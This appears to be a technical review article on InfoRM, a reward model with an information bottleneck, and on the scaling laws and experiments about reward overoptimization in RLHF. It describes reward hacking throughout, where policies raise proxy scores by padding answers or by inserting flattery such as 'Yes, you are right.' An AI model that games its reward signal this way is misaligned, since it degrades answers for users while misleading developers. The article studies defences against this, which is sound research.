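# InfoRM: an information-bottleneck reward model against reward hacking

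## Reward overoptimization and its scaling laws, 2022 to 2026

InfoRM is a method for training reward models, the learned scorers that stand in for human judgment while developers fine-tune a language model. Yuchun Miao and colleagues proposed it in 2024 to counter reward overoptimization, also known as reward hacking, in which a language model trained long enough against a reward model gets higher scores but gives worse answers. InfoRM compresses each answer into a narrow random code before scoring it, so that less information irrelevant to human preference can affect the score. By 2022, researchers had already measured overoptimization well enough to fit curves to it.

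### Training against a learned scorer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three standard stages, described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on prompts with good answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The SFT model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, people mark the answer they prefer in each pair, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

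Turning choices into scores takes an assumption. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693, so a useful one has to get below that. The probabilities and the loss depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes neither.

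Researchers describe how far training has moved the policy by its KL divergence from the SFT model. They take answers that the policy writes, compute for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the SFT model, and average the results. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero at the start and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the SFT model would rarely have written. RLHF training often charges for this movement, so that the policy maximizes

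average reward − η · KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

where η sets the price. The second term is the KL penalty. Its rationale is that the reward model learned from the SFT model's answers, and its scores deserve less trust the further the policy strays from them. Behind this lies Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Two curves for overoptimization

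Tracing this decline with human judges would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

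They optimized with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. For PPO, they set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of runs. Best-of-n samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It changes no weights, but the selected answers follow a different distribution from the SFT model's, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n.

In one of their examples, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked one about potholes, and the gold score rose again to 0.55. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages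 over many questions.

For those averages, let d be the square root of the KL divergence and let R be the gain in gold score over the SFT model. Gao and colleagues found that

- for best-of-n, R = d(a − b·d);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficient a sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b with a height of a²/4b. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats or about 148 samples, and the gain there is 1. At 60,000 samples, the most the team drew, the KL is about 10 nats and the gain has fallen to 0.66. The gain returns to zero at d = 4, a KL of 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples.

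The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently than the best-of-n curve. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain returns to zero at e times that distance, which is more than seven times the KL at the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the team did not expect it to hold near the start of training. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. They look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

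The best-of-n law has stronger support than the reinforcement learning law. The team chose its form after seeing data only up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the early part of each curve and checked the fit against the rest. This test was weaker because they had already seen the full curves when they chose the form.

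In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and b falls as the proxy grows. In reinforcement learning, one value of a fits every proxy size, and only b falls. A larger proxy therefore has little effect on the gold score early in a reinforcement learning run, but the score peaks later and higher. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL.

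*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design and found a similar effect of size. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on that model's scores. Every policy trained with judges that gave a score directly, without reasoning first, ended in severe reward hacking, but larger judges generally delayed it and raised the peak gold score.

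Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score, and most of b, to the policy leaving the range of answers on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Their reason for this explanation is that noise in the proxy is not enough to make the gold score fall rather than level off. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, selecting answers by proxy score raises the gold score however hard one selects. The gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, equal to the gold variance divided by the sum of the two variances, so it is half the proxy gain when the variances are equal. The explanation is an interpretation of the coefficients, and the experiments do not isolate it, but it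 identifies a problem that a method like InfoRM can target.

Answer quality often rises and then falls as a policy is optimized against an imperfect proxy, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It does no harm because it still ranks all answers correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

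### The KL penalty, ensembles and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, the natural defence against overoptimization, was not effective. When they varied its weight, with policy and proxy both at 1.2 billion parameters, the gold score depended only on the KL that the policy had reached. A heavier penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much as early stopping would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The team warned that the result could be sensitive to their training settings.

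Later evidence on KL penalties is mixed. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking either. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found more benefit. A 3-billion-parameter policy won 44.2% of comparisons with reference answers when trained without any penalty, and 52.8% with a tuned KL penalty. Both runs used early stopping, so the penalty probably does more than stop training early. However, the paper compared final win rates rather than gold scores at equal KL, so the two findings do not strictly conflict. Its proposed method, which penalizes steep gradients instead of KL, reached 59.2%.

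A different approach is to make the score itself more cautious. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data, differing only in their random seed, and combined their scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five;
- the lowest of the five (worst-case optimization);
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance among them (uncertainty-weighted optimization).

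The last two rely on the idea that an answer one reward model wrongly scores highly may not score highly with another. The experiments followed the setup of Gao and colleagues, using openly available models: a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. To be more realistic, the team also ran every experiment with 25% of the preference labels flipped, because human annotators agree with one another only about 60 to 75% of the time.

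With best-of-n, up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious score showed any overoptimization. Final gold scores for the ensembles were up to about 30% better than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% better with noisy ones. The plain mean did overoptimize on noisy labels, as expected, since one member's overly high score can raise it. With PPO, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced its performance considerably.

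An ensemble's worst-case score protects against overoptimization only if at least one member does not overrate the answer. Five models that start from the same pretrained network and train on the same preference pairs will tend to share any bias in those pairs, and a penalty on disagreement does not correct a bias they all share.

Developers can also collect fresh preference labels and retrain the reward model during optimization. If they do this k times, the reinforcement learning law implies an extra gain of b·d·log k, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Because the gain is logarithmic in k, each further round adds less than the one before. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that retraining slowed overoptimization in practice, with diminishing gains.

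### What more preference data buys

The 2022 laws left open how far a policy can be optimized with a given amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but found no clean rule for how a and b depend on it. They did find a threshold in the amount of data needed. With 2,000 comparisons, the average validation loss was 0.686, barely below the 0.693 of a reward model that has learned nothing. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while 8,000 distinct comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

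In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a rule. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The derivation models alignment as selecting the best of many responses. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of responses is admissible for a given prompt. The best of n such draws lies about s·√(2 log n) above the average, and selecting it takes about log n nats, which gives the √K term. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Since the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about responses outside that set, so the policy can do no better than pick the best admissible response inside it. The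 gain is therefore at most s·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))). A matching construction compares every pair among about √(2M) responses. For large M and K, its gain is within a factor of √2 of this bound, and label noise does not change the form of the law.

Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, supplied the gold scores. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The team tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score along its curve. They did this for best-of-n and for "tilting", which reweights the sampled responses to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In each setting, they fitted a straight line in √log M to the peak scores at ten values of M. The table gives the R² of each fit, the share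 of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

These fits are close, and they rule out anything like proportional growth. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, a line in M reaches only 0.571 and a line in √M 0.803. The fits distinguish √log M from plain log M much less clearly. Plain log M reaches 0.990 in the same setting, and for that smallest proxy it does slightly better than √log M when the labels are noisy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, though, statistical tests favour √log M.

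Either way the returns are meagre. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 and raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%. Another 40% would take roughly 60 billion comparisons. (The fitted lines have a free intercept, so the gold score itself need not rise by the same percentage.)

Based on this law, the paper also recommends letting the KL budget grow in step with log(pM). It does not estimate p, so the recommendation is hard to convert into a number of nats. Setting p to 1 does not fit the results. Best-of-8,192 sampling reaches a KL of only about 8 nats, so the formula would predict that extra data stops mattering at around 3,000 comparisons, but the measured gains kept growing far beyond that. The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it cannot separate the effect of more labels from that of more varied prompts. The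 paper leaves human preferences and the training of an actual policy to future work.

The most questionable assumption is that the rewards of different responses are independent. If they were, a reward model could learn nothing about one answer from a comparison between two others, and a proxy would be useless on any answer outside its training data. Yet all 128 test prompts were new to the proxies, so every gain in the experiment came from generalizing across answers. The theory represents this generalization only through the stylized fraction p. The curve has the predicted shape, but the derivation does not yet explain why real reward models should follow it.

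## The 2024 proposal: a reward model with an information bottleneck

The reward model in Gao and colleagues' example overrates length. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat errors like this as a main cause of overoptimization and try to prevent them when training the reward model. They call the problem reward misgeneralization, a term they take from a 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues.

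Reward models can misgeneralize even when preference labels are plentiful, because many scoring rules fit the same labels. Suppose annotators like detailed answers. Detailed answers tend to be long, so a reward model that only measures length will predict many of the annotators' choices correctly. A policy trained against that model can then raise its score by padding its answers without adding detail. Similarly, preference data full of harmful requests can lead to models that refuse harmless ones too. Miao and colleagues argue that KL penalties, ensembles and larger reward models do not address this problem.

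The team's February 2024 preprint, *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling*, also listed inconsistent preference labels as a cause of reward hacking and proposed adjusting the size of the bottleneck to guard against them. It used a different indicator of overoptimization as well. The NeurIPS version dropped all three.

### Mutual information and the bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a code S and a label Y it is

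I(S;Y) = average of log [ p(s, y) / (p(s) · p(y)) ]

Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent. If Y records which of two answers a person preferred, and the answers appear in random order, no variable can share more than log 2, or 0.693 nats, of information with Y. Two answers of ordinary length contain far more information than that, and most of it doesn't help predict Y.

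In 1999 Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, a method for finding a code S that predicts the label Y while retaining little information about the input X. It maximizes I(S;Y) − β·I(X;S), where β sets the penalty for each nat retained. Both terms are usually impossible to compute for complex inputs such as images or text. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced them with bounds that a neural network can estimate from samples.

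On a standard handwritten-digit recognition test, their method cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. It worked best when the code carried roughly 10 to 100 bits about each image. When β exceeded about 0.01, the code could no longer distinguish the ten digits, and the error rate rose sharply.

### From the objective to a training loss

In InfoRM, X is a prompt with two answers, S is the pair of codes for those answers, and Y is the human preference. The starting point is to maximize

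I(S;Y) − β·I(X;S|Y)

The second term is the information the codes contain about the answers beyond what the label provides. It cannot be computed directly, so the derivation replaces it with a computable upper bound.

The encoder sees the answers but not the label. Under that condition the chain rule of mutual information gives an identity that Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, also uses:

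I(X;S|Y) = I(X;S) − I(S;Y)

Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;S|Y) is at most I(X;S). Replacing I(X;S|Y) with I(X;S) gives the ordinary bottleneck objective, which is a lower bound on the original one.

The February preprint proved the same inequality from a different assumption, that the codes capture everything the answers reveal about the label. This may not be true of a code that loses information. The original bottleneck instead assumes that the code depends on the label only through the input, as *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) explains, and the inequality also holds under that assumption.

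Fischer objects to the ordinary bottleneck because it both rewards and penalizes information about the label. This makes little difference to InfoRM's exact objective. Using the ordinary form instead of the conditional one lowers the objective by β·I(S;Y), which is at most 0.07 nats when β is 0.1. The ordinary form with β = 0.1 also has the same optimum as the conditional form with β = 0.111.

Two more bounds make the objective computable. For the first term, a decoder network supplies an estimate q(y|s) of the label's probability given the codes, and

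I(S;Y) ≥ log 2 + average of log q(y|s)

The constant log 2 does not affect training. If q follows the Bradley–Terry model, the average of −log q is the usual pairwise loss, so minimizing that loss raises a lower bound on the preference information in the codes.

For the second term, computing I(X;S) exactly would require the distribution of codes over all possible answers. A fixed distribution r, called the prior, takes its place:

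I(X;S) ≤ average of KL(p(s|x) ‖ r(s))

InfoRM uses a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and spread 1 in every dimension. The encoder codes the two answers separately, so the divergence for the pair is the sum of two divergences. The loss for one pair is therefore

−log σ(g(s_chosen) − g(s_rejected)) + β·(KL_chosen + KL_rejected)

where g is the decoder that turns a code into a reward. This KL term is unrelated to the KL penalty in RLHF: it compares an answer's code with the prior while the reward model trains.

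### The network and its settings

The encoder is a language model with a new final layer. In the largest experiments it starts from Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot model that also serves as the SFT model. A standard reward model uses a linear layer to turn the language model's final hidden state into a single score. InfoRM's linear layer produces 256 numbers instead, a mean m and a spread v for each of 128 dimensions. The code is then

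s = m + v·ε

with fresh standard normal noise ε in each dimension. Writing the noise separately lets training adjust m and v by ordinary gradient descent. A small neural network, the decoder, converts the 128 sampled numbers into a reward.

The published reward formula includes the noise, so scoring the same answer twice can give different results. Decoding the mean alone would remove this variation.

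Miao and colleagues tried code lengths of 32, 64 and 128 and β values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They trained policies against the resulting reward models and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers to harmlessness prompts with the SFT model's. The best settings were a code length of 128 and a β of 0.1, the largest values tried, so the optimum may lie outside the range. In the February preprint, the best β was 0.0001, a thousand times smaller, with a code made of three vectors of 128 numbers each. A β that works in one implementation may therefore not suit another.

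### One dimension at work

The divergence of a normal distribution with mean m and spread v from the standard normal is

KL = ½ (m² + v² − 1 − log v²)

Suppose one dimension has mean +1 for the chosen answer, mean −1 for the rejected answer and a spread of 0.5 for both. Each code then costs 0.818 nats, and at β = 0.1 the pair adds 0.164 to the loss. If the decoder turns the difference into a reward gap of 1, the preference loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, ignoring the sampling noise. The saving of 0.380 exceeds the cost, so the dimension is worth keeping. (With a decoder that halves the code to get the reward, the noise raises the preference loss only to about 0.33.)

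If a dimension does not help prediction, any departure from the prior only increases the training loss. Training therefore pushes the dimension's mean to 0 and its spread to 1 for every answer, so it carries no information.

The example also shows that Fischer's objection has some practical basis. InfoRM penalizes moving chosen and rejected codes apart, even though that separation is what predicts the label. Fischer's method would give each label its own prior. With priors of spread 1 centred at +1 and −1, the penalty for each code in the example would be 0.318 nats instead of 0.818.

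### Spurious features that predict the label

The objective measures relevance only by the labels, so it cannot distinguish a feature that people value from one that merely accompanies it. If annotators chose the longer answer more often, length raises I(S;Y) just as accuracy or helpfulness does.

A small extension of the example shows how strong such a feature has to be. Suppose every pair has one longer and one shorter answer, and the longer one wins in a fraction p of pairs. One dimension has mean +m for the longer answer and −m for the shorter, with m small and the spread left at 1. The best decoder then lowers the preference loss by about (2p − 1)²·m², while the penalty adds β·m². Encoding length therefore pays whenever

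(2p − 1)² > β

At β = 0.1 the threshold is p = 0.66. The encoder therefore keeps length if the longer answer wins 70% of the time, but drops a good quality that picks the winner only 60% of the time if that quality has a dimension to itself. The encoder can combine several weakly predictive qualities into one number that passes the threshold, but length can be part of that combination too.

The bottleneck can still help with spurious features. If the code already captures detail, and length predicts nothing beyond what detail does, then dropping length reduces the nats in the code without reducing accuracy. The penalty also discourages memorizing quirks of individual training answers, since this can take many nats and provide at most 0.693 nats of information about one label. But if length is easy to detect and detail is hard, a reward model may learn to rely on length, and the penalty does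 not push it toward using detail instead.

The claim that InfoRM filters out information irrelevant to human preference holds only for information irrelevant to the labels. Only experiments can show whether this filtering is enough to reduce length bias, and the InfoRM paper's main evidence is the length of the answers that trained policies write.

In *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and Tao (2022) tested filtering more directly, but in odometry, the estimation of a camera's motion from sensor data. They trained a second network to reconstruct the input features from the internal code. With the largest version of this second network, the reconstruction error was 0.0387 for an ordinary model and 0.0444 for a bottleneck model, compared with 0.0541 when the network received only random noise. The bottleneck model had discarded part of the input but still estimated motion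 more accurately than the ordinary model. Sen Zhang and Dacheng Tao later worked on InfoRM.

### The borrowed generalization bound

InfoRM's theoretical guarantee also comes from the odometry paper. For n training examples, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues limits the expected gap between the loss on new data and the loss on training data:

gap ≤ C·√(2c²·I(X;S) / n)

Here c describes how widely the loss varies, and C is a factor below 1 that shrinks as the network loses information over more layers. The bound is tighter when the code contains less information, and halving I(X;S) divides the bound by about 1.4.

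Miao and colleagues print log I(X;S) instead of I(X;S) and cite the odometry paper for the proof. The original theorem has no logarithm there, and the altered formula cannot be right in general. It would limit the gap to zero or less when the code carries exactly 1 nat, and below 1 nat it would require the square root of a negative number. The slip also makes the guarantee look stronger. At 100 nats, √I is 10 but √(log I) is about 2.1.

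The correct version assumes that the prediction is a one-to-one function of the input and the network's parameters, which isn't true of a reward model because many different answers can deserve the same score. The assumption also conflicts with the purpose of a bottleneck, which is to discard information about the input. The prediction is computed from the bottleneck's code, so if the prediction determined the input, the code would have to determine it too and could discard nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be too restrictive, but defend it partly by arguing that pretrained features can stand in for raw inputs.

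Later theory gives the general idea better support. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) presents what it calls the first rigorous bound of this type for learned representations. It finds that generalization benefits from both a simple encoder and a simple code, and that limiting I(X;S) is one way to control performance but not a necessary one. The encoder's role matters for InfoRM because its penalty acts on the code, while its encoder remains a language model with up to 7 billion parameters.

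The odometry theorem would not cover RLHF even if it were flawless. It compares the training loss with the expected loss on new data from the same distribution, which for a reward model means new pairs of answers written by the same model that wrote the training pairs. Overoptimization happens after the policy has moved away from that model, and the theorem has no term for that distance.

Zhang and colleagues studied one change of distribution by training on simulated driving in clear conditions and testing on other scenes in rain and fog. The bottleneck reduced the rotation error by 18% and the translation error by 1%, which is some evidence that compression can help outside the training distribution. RLHF is a harder case because rain and fog occur independently of the model's errors, whereas a policy in training shifts towards the answers the reward model overrates.

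## Does InfoRM reduce overoptimization? Tests from 2024 to 2026

The theory does not cover RLHF, so the evidence for InfoRM comes from experiments. Miao and colleagues ran two kinds in 2024. In simulations, they treated a larger reward model's score as the true score, as Gao and colleagues had done. In tests on human preference data, where no true score exists, they used GPT-4 to compare the trained policies' answers.

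### Gold scores in the 2024 simulation

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The proxies started from Pythia models of 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model from Vicuna-7B. All the training data came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating RLHF. The SFT model wrote two answers to each of 20,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. PPO then trained the policy in one pass over another 20,000 instructions.

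Like Coste and colleagues, the team made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. This reduces the most information a label can carry about which answer the gold model prefers from 0.693 nats to 0.131. Noise also makes the bottleneck stricter. In the earlier length example, with β at 0.1, a feature was worth encoding if it predicted the winner in more than 66% of pairs. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it has to predict the gold model's real choice in about 82%. InfoRM should therefore drop more weak features, including useful ones.

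In the runs with 1.4-billion-parameter proxies, the gold score peaked and then fell with the standard reward model, and label noise made the fall worse. With InfoRM, the proxy and gold scores both rose throughout, with or without label noise. The baselines included an uncertainty-weighted ensemble, but the team left it out of the tests of proxy size and unfamiliar prompts.

A KL penalty helped the standard model up to a point. With noisy labels, raising its weight to 0.001 made training more stable, and raising it further lowered the final gold score. InfoRM did better than the penalized model across the weights tested. (Coste and colleagues needed a weight of 0.2 to stop a single reward model from overoptimizing, so these weights clearly don't transfer between set-ups.)

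Larger InfoRM proxies gave higher final gold scores, and switching to InfoRM helped more than enlarging a standard proxy. The team also ran PPO on prompts from Flan, a collection of instruction tasks that the proxies had not seen. The standard model's final gold score was much lower on these prompts than on AlpacaFarm prompts, while InfoRM's stayed fairly stable. Both tests used noisy labels.

### GPT-4's verdicts on human preference data

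The dialogue tests used Vicuna-7B and Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between answers, which has one part on helpfulness and another on harmlessness. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. AlpacaFarm prompts provided a test outside the training distribution, and a separate experiment trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost. The rest were ties. For example, 33.5% of the comparisons with the standard model on Anthropic-Helpful were ties.

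| InfoRM against | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 57.0 / 16.0 | 57.1 / 16.6 | 48.9 / 20.2 | 73.1 / 9.5 |
| Standard reward model | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
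| Weight-averaged models | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

The last row refers to WARM, a 2024 method that averages the parameters of several reward models into one. InfoRM matched WARM on AlpacaFarm, and WARM built from InfoRM models beat ordinary WARM there by 37.9% to 21.1%.

The team made the comparison fairer to the baselines by trying several learning rates and penalty weights for them and using the settings that did best against InfoRM. With a learning rate five times lower, the standard model would have lost 64.1% of the Anthropic-Helpful comparisons instead of 54.5%. The reliance on GPT-4 win rates is a weaker point. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that these rates depend on the prompt's wording, and readers cannot tell from a final win rate whether the losing policy got worse during training or never became good.

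### Answer length and accuracy on unfamiliar pairs

Policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained with the standard model on all twelve prompt sets the team plotted. This could be because InfoRM rewards length less, but a policy that stayed closer to the SFT model for any other reason might also write shorter answers, and the team did not compare lengths at equal KL.

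Accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, tests the reward model without a policy. On new pairs from the training distribution, InfoRM barely changed accuracy, which went from 73.62% to 73.72% for helpfulness and from 72.26% to 72.65% for harmlessness. Accuracy rose from 65.38% to 66.63% on AlpacaEval and from 40.63% to 46.87% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. If InfoRM generalizes better, its gains should be larger outside the training distribution, as they are here.

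Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, repeated the accuracy test with four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. InfoRM was ahead on all four benchmarks outside the training distribution, but only Llama2-7B showed the large TruthfulQA gain. The other three models gained 0.6 to 2.5 points. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the gains ranged from 3.8 points for Llama2-7B, the weakest base model on that test, to 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest.

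### Where InfoRM alone fell short

The 2025 paper repeated the full RLHF experiment with those four models and added PKU-SafeRLHF, a test set of unsafe requests. In every comparison, InfoRM again beat the standard reward model without a KL penalty, as well as the ensembles and WARM. Against the standard model with a KL penalty, the results depended on the type of prompt. The table gives InfoRM's wins and losses in percent.

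| Base model | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 45.2 / 19.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 39.6 / 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 61.5 / 13.4 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 39.6 / 32.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 56.4 / 10.6 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 24.0 / 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 44.8 / 19.5 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 31.5 / 35.5 |

InfoRM easily beat the standard model with a KL penalty on helpfulness, but lost to it on harmlessness when both used Qwen2.5-7B and, narrowly, when both used Llama3-8B. The harmlessness losses were due to the KL penalty. Without it, the standard Qwen model lost to InfoRM on Anthropic-Harmless by 69.7% to 5.9%. However, the penalty also made the standard Llama3-8B model considerably worse on helpfulness.

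Miao and colleagues report that InfoRM left some reward hacking on harmlessness data. Its win rate against the SFT model declined late in training on Anthropic-Harmless, but they found no such decline on the helpfulness datasets. They propose adding a penalty called IBL during RLHF to address the remaining hacking.

The 2025 paper also shows that the 2024 win rates came from a relatively favourable mix of prompts. It reprints the 2024 figures for Anthropic-Helpful and Anthropic-Harmless, with differences of at most 0.2 points, as results for a "low hacking-risk" setting with two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt. The new experiments used equal numbers of each. InfoRM lost only 11.4% of harmlessness comparisons to the KL-penalized model in the easier setting, but 28.4% with equal numbers and Llama2-7B, the model from which Vicuna-7B derives. Other details of the setup may have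 changed too.

### Tests by other groups

At least two other groups have trained InfoRM as a baseline for their own competing methods, so they had less reason to tune it carefully than its inventors did.

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object that InfoRM does not constrain any particular bias, so it is not guaranteed to remove one. Their method, DIR, requires the developer to name the bias. For length, DIR trains a small network to predict which of two answers is longer from the reward model's internal features, and penalizes the reward model when those features make the prediction possible. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

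They used PPO on 20,000 prompts to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, and a Llama-3-8B model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The standard reward model was Skywork, an open model. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following, and the win rate against the original policy on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations.

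| Reward model | Benchmarks, Instruct | Benchmarks, SFT | MT-Bench, Instruct | MT-Bench, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 62.8 | 55.7 | – | – |
| Standard | 63.3 | 56.9 | 51.3 | 49.4 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 55.3 | 51.9 | 46.9 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.3 |

Training with InfoRM did no better than leaving the policy alone. On the Instruct policy, its deficit against the standard model comes from one benchmark, TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. The policy scored 32.6% on TriviaQA before PPO, 30.6% after training with InfoRM and 49.0% after training with the standard model. PPO on general prompts is unlikely to have taught that many facts, so a change in how the policy formats its answers is a more likely cause. On the other eight benchmarks, InfoRM averages 66.8% and the standard model 65.1%. On the SFT policy, InfoRM stays behind even without TriviaQA. These scores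 are weak evidence about overoptimization, since most of the benchmarks measure abilities that the policy already had.

Li and colleagues also tested flattery by inserting "Yes, you are right." at the start of some training answers. They varied how many pairs contained the phrase and how often it appeared in the preferred answer. InfoRM was more accurate overall than a standard model in all nine settings, by 1.3 to 4.2 points, but DIR beat InfoRM in eight of them.

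The length example extends to this case. If a share γ of pairs contains the phrase in one of the two answers, and the phrase is in the preferred answer in a fraction p of those pairs, encoding it improves InfoRM's objective when (2p − 1)²·γ/(2 − γ) > β. With p at 0.7, the left side is 0.02, 0.04 and 0.11 for γ of 20%, 40% and 80%. With β at 0.1, InfoRM should therefore ignore the phrase in the first two cases and only just start to use it in the third. Li and colleagues measured accuracy before and after adding the phrase to the rejected answers. InfoRM's accuracy changed by +0.6, +0.9 and −2.4 points, and the standard model's by −2.1, −1.8 and −6.7. These results fit the prediction only loosely, because InfoRM also lost 2.4 points in one setting where the phrase had no predictive value, and Li and colleagues may have used a different β.

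They also found that InfoRM took 75 minutes to train, compared with 50 for a standard reward model, although Miao and colleagues had described it as requiring no extra computation.

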